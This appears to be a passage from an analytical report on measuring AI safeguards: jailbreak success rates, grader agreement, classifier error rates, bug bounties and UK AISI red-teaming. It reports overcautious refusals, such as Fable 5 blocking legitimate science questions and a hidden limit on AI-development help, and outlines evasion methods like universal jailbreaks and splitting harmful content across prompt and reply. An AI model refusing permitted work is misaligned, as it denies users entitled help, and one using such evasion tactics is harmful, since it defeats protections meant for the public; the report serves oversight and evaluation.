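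Rechecking each apparently successful attack removes many that were wrongly flagged. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. In the June 2026 version, three other models rechecked every apparent success. One of them confirmed 99–100% of the successes it reviewed, so the panel was a weaker check than its size suggested. The revised version uses five graders from five companies and counts an attack as successful only if at least four agree.

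This check confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of apparent successes, depending on the target and the type of attack. At the low end, the unchecked success rate was more than six times the confirmed one. The rate also depends on how many graders must agree. On the attacks that all three models faced, the success rate against Opus 4.8 is 10.39% if one grader's vote is enough and 1.37% if all five must agree. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every voting rule, so its ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

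The panel saw only responses that the first grader had flagged, so it could not correct cases where that grader had wrongly failed to flag a response. Graders can also agree and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports some harmful behaviours on which graders were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

### What a clean result shows

A model graded as refusing all 500 requests in a test may still fail on others of the same kind. If it fails on a share p of such requests and the grader makes no mistakes, the chance of 500 clean results is (1 − p)^500, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.6%. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent tests with no failures is about 3/n, here 3/500, or 0.6%. If the grader misses 23.6% of harmful responses, as FAR.AI's did, the bound rises to about 0.8%.

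This works only if the 500 requests are independent. A tester can produce 500 requests by writing 25 templates and 20 variations of each, for example by changing the name of a chemical. If all the variations of a template pass or fail together, the test has only 25 independent results, and the bound is about 3/25, or 12%.

The variations are usually only partly alike. If m is the number of variations per template and r is the correlation between their results, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1) × r). With r at 0.5, the 500 requests count as about 48 independent ones and the bound is about 6%. With r at 0.1, they count as about 172 and the bound is 1.7%. A developer that reports 500 prompts should therefore also say how many templates they came from. Timm and colleagues make a similar correction when they count jailbreaks. They measure how many techniques two jailbreaks share and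 count a pair of near-duplicates as less than two jailbreaks.

A persistent attacker can have good odds of success even if a safeguard rarely fails. If each attempt succeeds 0.6% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is 1 − 0.994^200, or about 70%. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 63%, so the over-99% figure that Anthropic gave for Fable 5's new classifier is less reassuring than it sounds.

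Real attempts are rarely independent either. Suppose that 10% of harmful requests get through 6% of the time and the other 90% never do. The average success rate is still 0.6% per attempt. But if each attacker tries one request 200 times, only about 10% of attackers will succeed, not 70%, because repetition makes success almost certain for the vulnerable requests and makes no difference for the rest.

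Other kinds of dependence between attempts raise the risk, because an attacker may learn from each refusal and a jailbreak that works once will often work again. Account bans reduce the risk. If each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success and the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance of a success from that account is about 3%, although the attacker may open another.

Testers can estimate the effect of repeated attempts without making thousands of them per request. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a beta distribution to model how the chance of success varies between requests. In their model, the share of requests on which all N attempts fail shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, so a larger α means a faster decline. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted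 the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. One attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A regulator would therefore learn more from a curve of success against number of attempts than from a single rate.

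### What a regulator could conclude about GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, handle requests for prohibited content. The score is the share of responses that do not break OpenAI's policy, so a safe partial answer counts as a success, as does a refusal. Because earlier models had scored nearly full marks on an older test, OpenAI built a harder one from real conversations, focusing on cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. It ran the test without system-level safeguards such as classifiers. OpenAI cautions that readers should generally not compare these scores with those in other system cards, because policies, graders and data change over time.

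These choices make sense for engineers looking for weak spots, but they limit what a regulator can learn. Because the test consists of hard cases, a 5% failure rate would not mean that users get prohibited content in 5% of conversations. OpenAI forecasts rates in ordinary use separately, from past traffic. The test result also would not describe the product that people use, where classifiers might catch nearly all of those failures, or very few if the same requests also mislead the classifiers.

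Comparing models within the card is fairer, because OpenAI includes scores for recent versions of its earlier models, but a test built from old failures can still favour a new model. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of requests, but on different ones. On a test made up entirely of the older model's failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one 100%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI's test is surely less extreme, but it may have some of the same bias.

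The card's biology scores are more informative because they include harmless requests. They too describe the model's own responses, without the classifiers.

| Model | Safe responses to severe requests | Safe responses to dual-use requests | Harmless requests not wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
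| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

A regulator could conclude that Sol on its own responds unsafely to roughly one in 18 of these severe requests, and that OpenAI therefore relies on its other safeguards to stop those. It could also conclude that Sol refuses far fewer harmless biology questions than GPT-5.4 did.

It is harder to tell whether Sol is less safe than GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls the change a slight regression but doesn't give the number of prompts alongside the scores. If each model answered a separate sample of 500 severe requests, the 1.5-percentage-point fall would have a margin of error of about 2.7 points and could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 requests per model, the margin would be under one point, and the fall would almost certainly be real.

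### Raising the score without improving the safeguard

The easiest way for a model to get a high refusal rate on harmful requests is to refuse many harmless ones too. GPT-5.4 has the best scores in the table on both kinds of risky request, but it also wrongly refused nearly a third of the harmless ones. A model that declined every question about biology would score 100% in the first two columns. Models and classifiers therefore both need to be tested on a matched set of harmless requests, each with the same subject, vocabulary and level of detail as a harmful one, so that they cannot do well on both sets by reacting to the word "virus".

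Unanswered requests cause a similar problem. In Franco's tests, Fable 5 returned a non-empty response to 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Under the strongest type of attack, the success rate was 5.02% for Fable 5 and 8.52% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that each model answered, the rates were nearly equal, at 9.74% and 10.13%. An empty response gives an attacker nothing, so Fable 5's lower success rate is an advantage. But without harmless requests put to the models in the same way, nobody can tell whether Fable 5 was detecting attacks or just leaving many requests unanswered.

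A developer can also fill a test with requests so blatant that almost any model declines them. If an older model with known weaknesses also refuses 99% of them, the test is too easy to show that the new safeguard is strong. Running the requests on a version of the model without safeguards also helps. If that version cannot give a useful answer to a request, refusing it prevents no harm, and the request should not count towards the score.

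Leaked test prompts are harder to detect. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a model can solve a hacking task from memory if the task was in its training data. They discuss tests of ability, but refusal tests have a similar problem, because a model can learn to decline 500 particular prompts and still answer the same requests when they are reworded. A developer might cause this by accident by training on a public collection that includes the test.

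The usual way to keep developers from training a model on the test prompts is to have an outside body write the test set and keep it hidden. If the tester sends the prompts through the developer's ordinary API, however, they may remain in the developer's logs. The tester therefore needs either an agreement that the developer will not keep the prompts or a new set for each test. Testers can also reword public prompts and compare the refusal rates. A model that refuses 99% of the originals but only 90% of the reworded versions has probably learned the test prompts.

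Finally, a developer can change what counts as harm. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests into one and renamed its "violence" category "gore". It disclosed and explained both changes, and there is no sign that it meant to improve its scores. But merging tests can hide a weakness. A model that scores 98% on 300 hate prompts and 80% on 100 harassment prompts gets 93.5% on the combined test. A change in policy has a larger effect. If a developer decides to allow some exploit work that it used to prohibit, responses that used to fail the test will pass without any change to the model.

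Gekker and colleagues recommend that experts agree on thresholds while designing a test, to avoid arguing about them after seeing the results. The same should apply to the definition of harm and the grader's instructions. If a developer later has good reason to change these, it can grade its stored responses under both versions and publish both scores. For example, if last year's responses score 92% under the old definition and 97% under the new one, a new model that scores 97% under the new definition is no improvement.

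## Classifier error rates

When a model answers a harmful request, a classifier may still stop the answer before the user sees it. A developer can run the classifier over millions of conversations and report how often it was wrong. Harmful requests are so rare in ordinary use that this error rate can be very low even when nearly all the classifier's flags are false alarms, so it is not necessarily firmer evidence than a refusal rate.

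### From a score to a decision

A classifier gives each piece of text a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic classifier that updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word) the model writes. The system stops the answer as soon as the score passes the threshold.

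Three rates describe the results:

- recall, the share of harmful content that the classifier flags;
- the false-positive rate, the share of harmless content that it flags;
- precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. The numbers below, invented for illustration, show one classifier at three thresholds. The classifier screens 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful.

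| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.05% | 20 | about 5,000 |
| 0.7 | 95% | 0.5% | 5 | about 50,000 |
| 0.4 | 99% | 5% | 1 | about 500,000 |

The developer could truthfully advertise 99% recall or a 0.05% false-positive rate, but no user would get both, because the classifier reaches them at different thresholds. Together, the two figures describe the classifier's actual performance only if they are measured at the same threshold.

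A better classifier improves one error rate without worsening the other. A regulator can check whether a developer has built a better classifier or only moved the threshold by holding one rate fixed and comparing the other. Sharma and colleagues set thresholds this way for their two classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies. They tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. Under one limit, false positives could rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

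### Why nearly all flags are wrong

At the middle threshold, the classifier catches 95 harmful conversations and raises about 50,000 false alarms. Its precision is 95 / 50,095, or just under 0.2%, so a reviewer would read more than 500 flagged conversations for each harmful one. The general formula is:

> precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

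The base rate is the share of all conversations that are harmful, here one in 100,000. On a test set that is half harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.5%. A regulator can therefore learn almost nothing about live traffic from the precision a developer reports on a balanced test set.

Reading all the flags at five minutes per conversation would take one person more than two years of full-time work. A developer also cannot sensibly ban people after one flag, since more than 99.8% of those bans would be mistakes. It could instead wait for repeated flags on the same account, which would rarely occur by chance. But a virologist's conversations may look suspicious every day, so this method also picks out specialists.

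A second classifier can shorten the queue. Suppose it keeps 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and only 1% of the harmless ones. About 90 harmful and 500 harmless conversations then remain, which raises precision to about 15% but lowers overall recall to about 90%. The gain is smaller if the second classifier tends to flag the same harmless conversations as the first.

Anthropic's two-stage design works on this principle. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier. The probe can have a low threshold because its flags only trigger a second check. The paper also reports that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Pairing a classifier with the probe is therefore more useful than pairing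 it with another separate classifier, because the probe is less likely to repeat its mistakes.

### Why recall on a fixed test set is too high

A fixed test set counts each attack once, but real attackers drop techniques that fail and repeat those that work, so recall on the test set can overstate recall in use. For example, suppose a test set has equal numbers of attacks from 20 jailbreak techniques. A classifier that stops every attack from 19 of them but none from the twentieth has 95% recall. If half of real attempts then use the twentieth technique and the rest use the other 19, recall falls to 50%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

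Test attacks also tend to resemble the training data. Anthropic trains these classifiers largely on synthetic examples. A language model writes them from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and then rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. If the test attacks are produced the same way, high recall may show only that the classifier detects attacks of that kind.

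Sharma and colleagues tested on 5,681 attempts whose techniques were absent from the training data. However, all the attempts pursued the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so they are weaker evidence about other questions than the same number of attempts on varied questions would be. Cunningham and colleagues later built a test set of about 7,000 exchanges using only testers whose work had never gone into training. They then chose how to weight two classifiers' scores by what worked best on that same test set, which makes the result look better than it should. The effect is probably small, since equal weights did almost as well.

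Neither precaution lets an attacker respond to the new classifier. Anthropic let attackers do so in February 2025, when it opened a system guarded by Constitutional Classifiers to the public for a week and left the classifiers unchanged. The company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the classifiers had stopped over 95% of synthetic attacks. The public demo resisted attack for five days, but by the end of the week four entrants had obtained answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

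The demo was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic could also have patched a live product during the week. Even so, few readers who saw the 95% figure would have expected a universal jailbreak within seven days.

### Constitutional Classifiers from 2025 to 2026

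Sharma and colleagues tuned the first prototype for robustness, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it barely usable as a product. Testers found no universal jailbreak in it, but this is weak evidence that a more usable classifier would be as robust, since lowering the false-positive rate usually lets more attacks through.

An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons alone, cut the success rate of test jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computation. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. That figure understates the effect of wider protection on refusals. When the improved method covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The increase in refusals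 was also more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

In the 2025 system, one classifier read only the prompt and another read only the reply, so an attacker could spread harmful content across the two without either looking harmful alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange, then looked for ways to reduce the compute it needed. Their comparison covers four systems. A serious break here is a jailbreak that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

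| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious breaks per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one second | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe first, probe and classifier second | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

The reduction in computation is large and credible. The evidence for better robustness is weaker because it rests on very few breaks. Testers found one serious break in about 198,000 queries to the final system, compared with about 3.7 expected at the 2025 design's rate. If breaks occur independently, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

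Anthropic's summary also makes the fall in refusals look larger than it probably was. It reports a rate of 0.05%, "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system", based on the 0.38% from 2025. The 0.38% is an increase over the refusals of an unguarded model, measured on a small sample, whereas the 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the classifiers flagged over a month. In the researchers' table, the 2025 design refuses 0.073%, so the drop is about a third. Two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

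The same summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes every flag, correct or not. The difference is small if harmful traffic is very rare, because nearly all the flags are then false positives. In any case, harmless refusals cannot exceed 0.05% of traffic. A developer that doesn't know how many of its flags are correct can still use the total as an upper limit on false positives, but not on the number of harmful queries its classifier misses.

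### Three recent claims

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's safeguards achieved "an early 93.5% recall on key prompts" from red-teamers attempting six new tasks. OpenAI built the tasks with outside experts to prepare for models that could help create novel biological threats. It gives no false-positive rate for this result, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards recognised the threats or flagged almost everything about pathogens. It also doesn't explain which prompts counted as key, or how many there were. The number of prompts matters because 93.5% could mean 29 of 31, which is compatible with a true recall of about 79% to 98%, or 1,870 of 2,000, which is compatible with about 92% to 95%.

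A separate test in the same system card found recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The card doesn't report a false-positive rate for this test either. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard, using borderline cases from real traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples. The safeguards therefore probably catch more than 80.6% of ordinary cyber misuse, but perhaps a smaller share of the misuse that skilled attackers design to evade them. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing.

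The cybersecurity result also shows how much the layers overlap. Recall was 74.9% for the check on prompts and 79.8% for the check on replies. Assuming both figures describe the same examples, the two checks together would have caught about 95% if their misses were independent. They caught 80.6%, only 0.8 percentage points more than the reply check alone.

OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models, but it gives no figure for precision, the share of blocked requests that are harmful. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 1,000 requests, 500 of them harmful, and the new ones block 10,000. If 5,000 of those are harmful, the new safeguards are a great improvement. If only 550 are, they stop 50 more harmful requests and block 8,950 more harmless ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the new measures can create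 friction for harmless users. It also says its reasoning monitor, the model that makes the final decision on flagged content, performs comparably to GPT-5.5's. Much of the increase may therefore come from a stricter policy, or from sending the monitor more content, rather than from better judgement.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) announced an update that cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. It doesn't give the classifier's recall before or after the update. Anthropic writes only that it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. This is plausible because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so Anthropic could unblock many harmless ones without unblocking dangerous ones. Anthropic also rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts and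 retrained the classifier, which can make it better at separating harmful queries from harmless ones in a way that changing the threshold can't.

The August announcement applies the 85% figure to biology fallbacks in general, but Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the later description is right, the figure doesn't cover researchers, whose work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

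The Fable 5.1 announcement has a similar problem. It reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity than before, but part of the drop came from allowing the model to search for software vulnerabilities, so some of the apparent gain in accuracy comes from a change in policy. As with refusal rates, scoring the old and new versions under both policies would separate the two effects.

### What Fable 5's safety margin cost

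Anthropic set a much larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It later explained that the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it refined the biology classifier.

Anthropic said at launch that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users were affected much more. *The Batch*, an AI newsletter, gathered results from outside testers in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests long projects. The testing firm Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

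Vals AI also scored Fable 5 twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, the second best of any model. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered 37.6% of the questions after Fable 5 refused them. Since these are exam questions, this suggests a false-positive rate of at least 37.6% on advanced science. On the Vals Index, which covers economically useful tasks, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

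Testers could not always tell which model had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for those diverted to Opus 4.8, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private test because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days. *The Batch* points out that scores measured without the classifiers describe a product the public cannot use, and that scores measured with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic retunes the classifiers.

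Later versions reduced the burden without removing it, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still directs teams whose legitimate work is affected to verification programmes.

### Why blocks and complaints prove little

The number of blocked requests can rise because the classifier has improved, more people are attacking, or one person has retried the same request 500 times. It does not include harmful requests that the classifier missed.

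Complaints are no better as a measure of safety. Attackers who succeed don't complain, and a classifier that never fired would draw no complaints. Complaints also undercount false positives, because some people give up without complaining and others never learn that a safeguard affected them. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that limited its help with developing frontier AI models without telling users. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations produced 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests. Fortune (2026) reported that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false positives.

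Full reporting on a classifier would contain:

- recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold in use, with the number of test items and the date;
- recall on attacks that people wrote after the developer had fixed the threshold, while they could see what it blocked;
- false-positive rates for specialists such as biologists and security engineers, alongside the average for all users;
- the precision of live flags, from human review of a random sample;
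- the effect of any change in policy, separate from the effect of a change in the classifier;
- a test of the whole system, since a correct flag doesn't always stop the text. In Anthropic's first trial, a software error let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Developers cannot measure recall directly on live traffic. In the worked example, the classifier missed five conversations among the almost 10 million it did not flag. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding even one. Reading those that scored just below the threshold would improve the odds, but would still miss any attack that the classifier scored as harmless. Developers therefore have to estimate recall from attacks that they or others stage, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how skilled those attackers are.

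## Red teaming, bug bounties and the cost of finding a jailbreak

Staged attacks are needed to estimate a classifier's recall, and they also provide evidence of how much work it takes to get past a safeguard. Red teamers can try something else when an attack fails, whereas a refusal rate comes from a fixed list of requests. But if a red team finds nothing, the safeguard may be strong, or the team may have been inexperienced, rushed or barred from tools that a criminal would use.

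### What goes into a result

The jailbreaks attackers find depend on their skill, time, access and pay, and on the tasks they attempt. Access can make a large difference. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, model versions with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so testers could probe the others separately. A criminal has none of this and would probably need longer to find the same jailbreak. But a jailbreak found with inside access may work for anyone who gets a copy.

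Pay affects who takes part in a bounty and for how long. If a bounty offers $20,000 for a universal jailbreak and a skilled tester needs 100 hours to find one, the work pays $200 an hour. If a stronger safeguard raises that to 1,000 hours, the work pays $20 an hour, and the best testers, who are the most likely to break it, will probably leave.

The model must be able to do the tasks, since otherwise even a perfect jailbreak would fail. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) describes cyber tasks such as exploiting flaws, writing ransomware and breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so when testers could not get the stronger Fable 5 to finish one, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

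A useful report also records whether the attackers found a jailbreak, how long it took, how many kinds of request it worked on and how long a task it could sustain. OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on only one cyber task, because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attack would take much more effort.

There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". Anthropic's system card uses the term for jailbreaks that unblock most or all cyber tasks. OpenAI's outside testers had to get harmful output on multiple examples before OpenAI tried the attack on longer tasks. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI require success on at least 75% of the test requests in one domain. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests would fail FAR.AI's test but could pass OpenAI's initial check.

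### What finding nothing shows

Suppose attackers work for 1,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak. If such attackers find jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none is e^(−1,000r). That chance is 5% when r is about 0.003, or one jailbreak per 333 hours. This is the rule of three again, with hours in place of test requests.

So the result rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate faster than one jailbreak per 333 hours, but slower rates, such as one per 400 hours, are still possible. At one per 333 hours, ten such people each working a 40-hour week would have about a 70% chance of finding a jailbreak that week.

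The bound applies only to attackers like those who took part. If experts contributed 20 of the 1,000 hours, the bound for experts is 3/20 jailbreaks per hour, or about one every seven hours. Another 1,000 hours from beginners would halve the overall bound, but a regulator would learn nothing more about experts.

The calculation also treats all hours as equally productive. Five people who spend 200 hours each will learn how the safeguard behaves, while 500 people who spend two hours each will mostly repeat the same early attempts. If a jailbreak takes 20 hours of groundwork, nobody in the larger group will find it. A developer should therefore report hours per person as well as the total.

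A null result also applies only to the version that people attacked. Red teamers found no universal jailbreak for the barely usable prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, but people did find one for the more usable version in the public demo.

### Fable 5's bounty and the other outside tests

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 lists seven outside tests of the model's cyber safeguards. Several used Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5.

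| Attackers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty run with the testing firm Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on single tasks |
| Private Gray Swan bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five more on an automated method | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
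| 10a Labs | Similar safeguards, model not stated | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed, but uneven blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer malicious tasks |

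The often-repeated figure of 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak comes from the public bounty, which was run on Opus 4.8. It is still some evidence about Fable 5, because both models used the same classifier, though Anthropic had to train a separate probe for each.

There is much less evidence from the bounty on Fable 5 itself. Participants in the public bounty made about 100 attempts an hour. If the private bounty's 2,000 submissions came at the same pace, they represent about 20 hours of testing, which gives an upper bound on the rate of one jailbreak every seven hours. A very strong safeguard could produce this result, but so could one that a good tester could break in a day.

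The rules of both bounties restricted attackers. Participants could write the system prompt and use other tools and models, as long as the tested model did the key intellectual work. But they had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic also notes that identity checks and the short duration limited the number of attempts on Fable 5. It later continued the private bounty as hourly paid work, partly to keep participants engaged, which should make experts less likely to leave.

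UK AISI, by contrast, combined manual and automated attacks with help from cybersecurity experts. Its early progress is compatible with the bounty result, because answers to single questions would not have completed a bounty task. When Fable 5 launched, UK AISI was still adapting its attack to work on long tasks.

The unnamed partner's result is harder to reconcile with UK AISI's. Both attacked the launch version with single harmful cyber requests. The partner got no harmful answers with 30 public jailbreaks, but UK AISI got some within hours using a jailbreak it had developed itself. Developers can study public jailbreaks and train against them, so resistance to those is weak evidence that a safeguard will resist a new jailbreak.

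Anthropic expects its cyber classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This claim is better than most because it specifies who is attacking and for how long, though UK AISI's interim result neither confirms nor refutes it. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic calls breaking the safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That description fits the bounty results better than it fits what UK AISI achieved in under a week.

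### What UK AISI has broken

A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one, because a failure may only mean that the attackers were weak. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 after six hours of work, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final version.

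UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI tried to fix each jailbreak it reported. OpenAI states that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and that some let the model complete long tasks such as developing exploits. The jailbreaks also did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

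By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. If the fixes were helping, each round of testing would take longer than the last, for example 4, 20 and then 90 hours, as testers ran out of easy jailbreaks. Times of 4, 5 and 4 hours would mean that OpenAI had fixed individual jailbreaks without making the next one harder to find. OpenAI reports only that the testers' work often took only hours.

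UK AISI and CAISI also attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found universal jailbreaks, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In response, Anthropic changed the system's architecture and improved particular filters. In these cases, red teaming probably did more to improve the safeguards than to show that they worked.

The best evidence that jailbreaks are becoming harder to find is a comparison in UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. An expert needed about 40 times as long to find a universal biology jailbreak in one model as in another released six months earlier. The two jailbreaks performed similarly. Davies, a UK AISI researcher, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, probably referring to the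 same pair of models.

Comparing two models cannot establish an industry-wide trend, and the 40-fold figure may be imprecise. If each time came from a single search, and search times varied as randomly as the waits between rare accidents, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to more than 1,500. Expert search times probably vary less than that, so a large improvement is likely, but a regulator should not rely on the exact figure of 40.

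The same safeguards can also be much harder to bypass for some subjects than for others. Davies reports that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. UK AISI, quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, attributes differences in robustness mostly to how much effort and resource the company has invested. UK AISI had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

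The 2026 cyber results do not clearly continue the improvement seen in biology. Finding a jailbreak took six hours for GPT-5.5 and "often within hours" for GPT-5.6, close to the seven hours for biology in the earlier comparison. But in the cyber tests UK AISI attacked safeguards on long automated tasks and had different access, so the times are not directly comparable.

There is even less public evidence on newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer tasks. It cites offline tests, internal and external attacks, and checks that old jailbreaks no longer work, but it doesn't report hours spent, numbers of attempts or times to a successful attack. UK AISI has published a test of whether Astra takes unsanctioned actions in simulations, but it does not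 appear to have published a time to jailbreak for any model released since September.

### Automated red teaming

Programs can attack a safeguard far more often than people can, and a developer can run the same program on each new version of the safeguard. Anthropic built an attacking agent from a version of Opus 4.7 that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. The agent could run the target model for up to 400 turns, split a task into smaller parts, and go back or start again when it was blocked.

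The same attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the test tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57% and Fable 5 to complete 5%, each with its usual safeguards. A weak attacker therefore cannot explain the whole difference. The attacker's success against the older models shows that the attack worked and that the tasks were possible.

Anthropic developed this agent as part of its work to improve the classifiers. If it trained the classifiers on the agent's attacks, part of the fall to 5% may be specific to this agent. An agent that the classifier team had never seen would give a fairer test.

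OpenAI used much more computing power in its automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The search took the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one Nvidia A100 GPU. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software flaws.

With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks when OpenAI used the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the jailbreak and the initial safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI added further protections it solved none. The jailbreak itself hardly reduced the model's ability, so the safeguards caused the drop. The final result applies only to that jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about when it improved the safeguards.

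UK AISI's experts found jailbreaks that could sustain long tasks, often within hours. OpenAI does not give those jailbreaks' success rates on CyberGym, so nobody can compare the two results exactly. But 700,000 GPU hours clearly did not exhaust the attacks people could find. Computing time measures how long a program searched, and a poor search method can run for decades without trying an attack that works.

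### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

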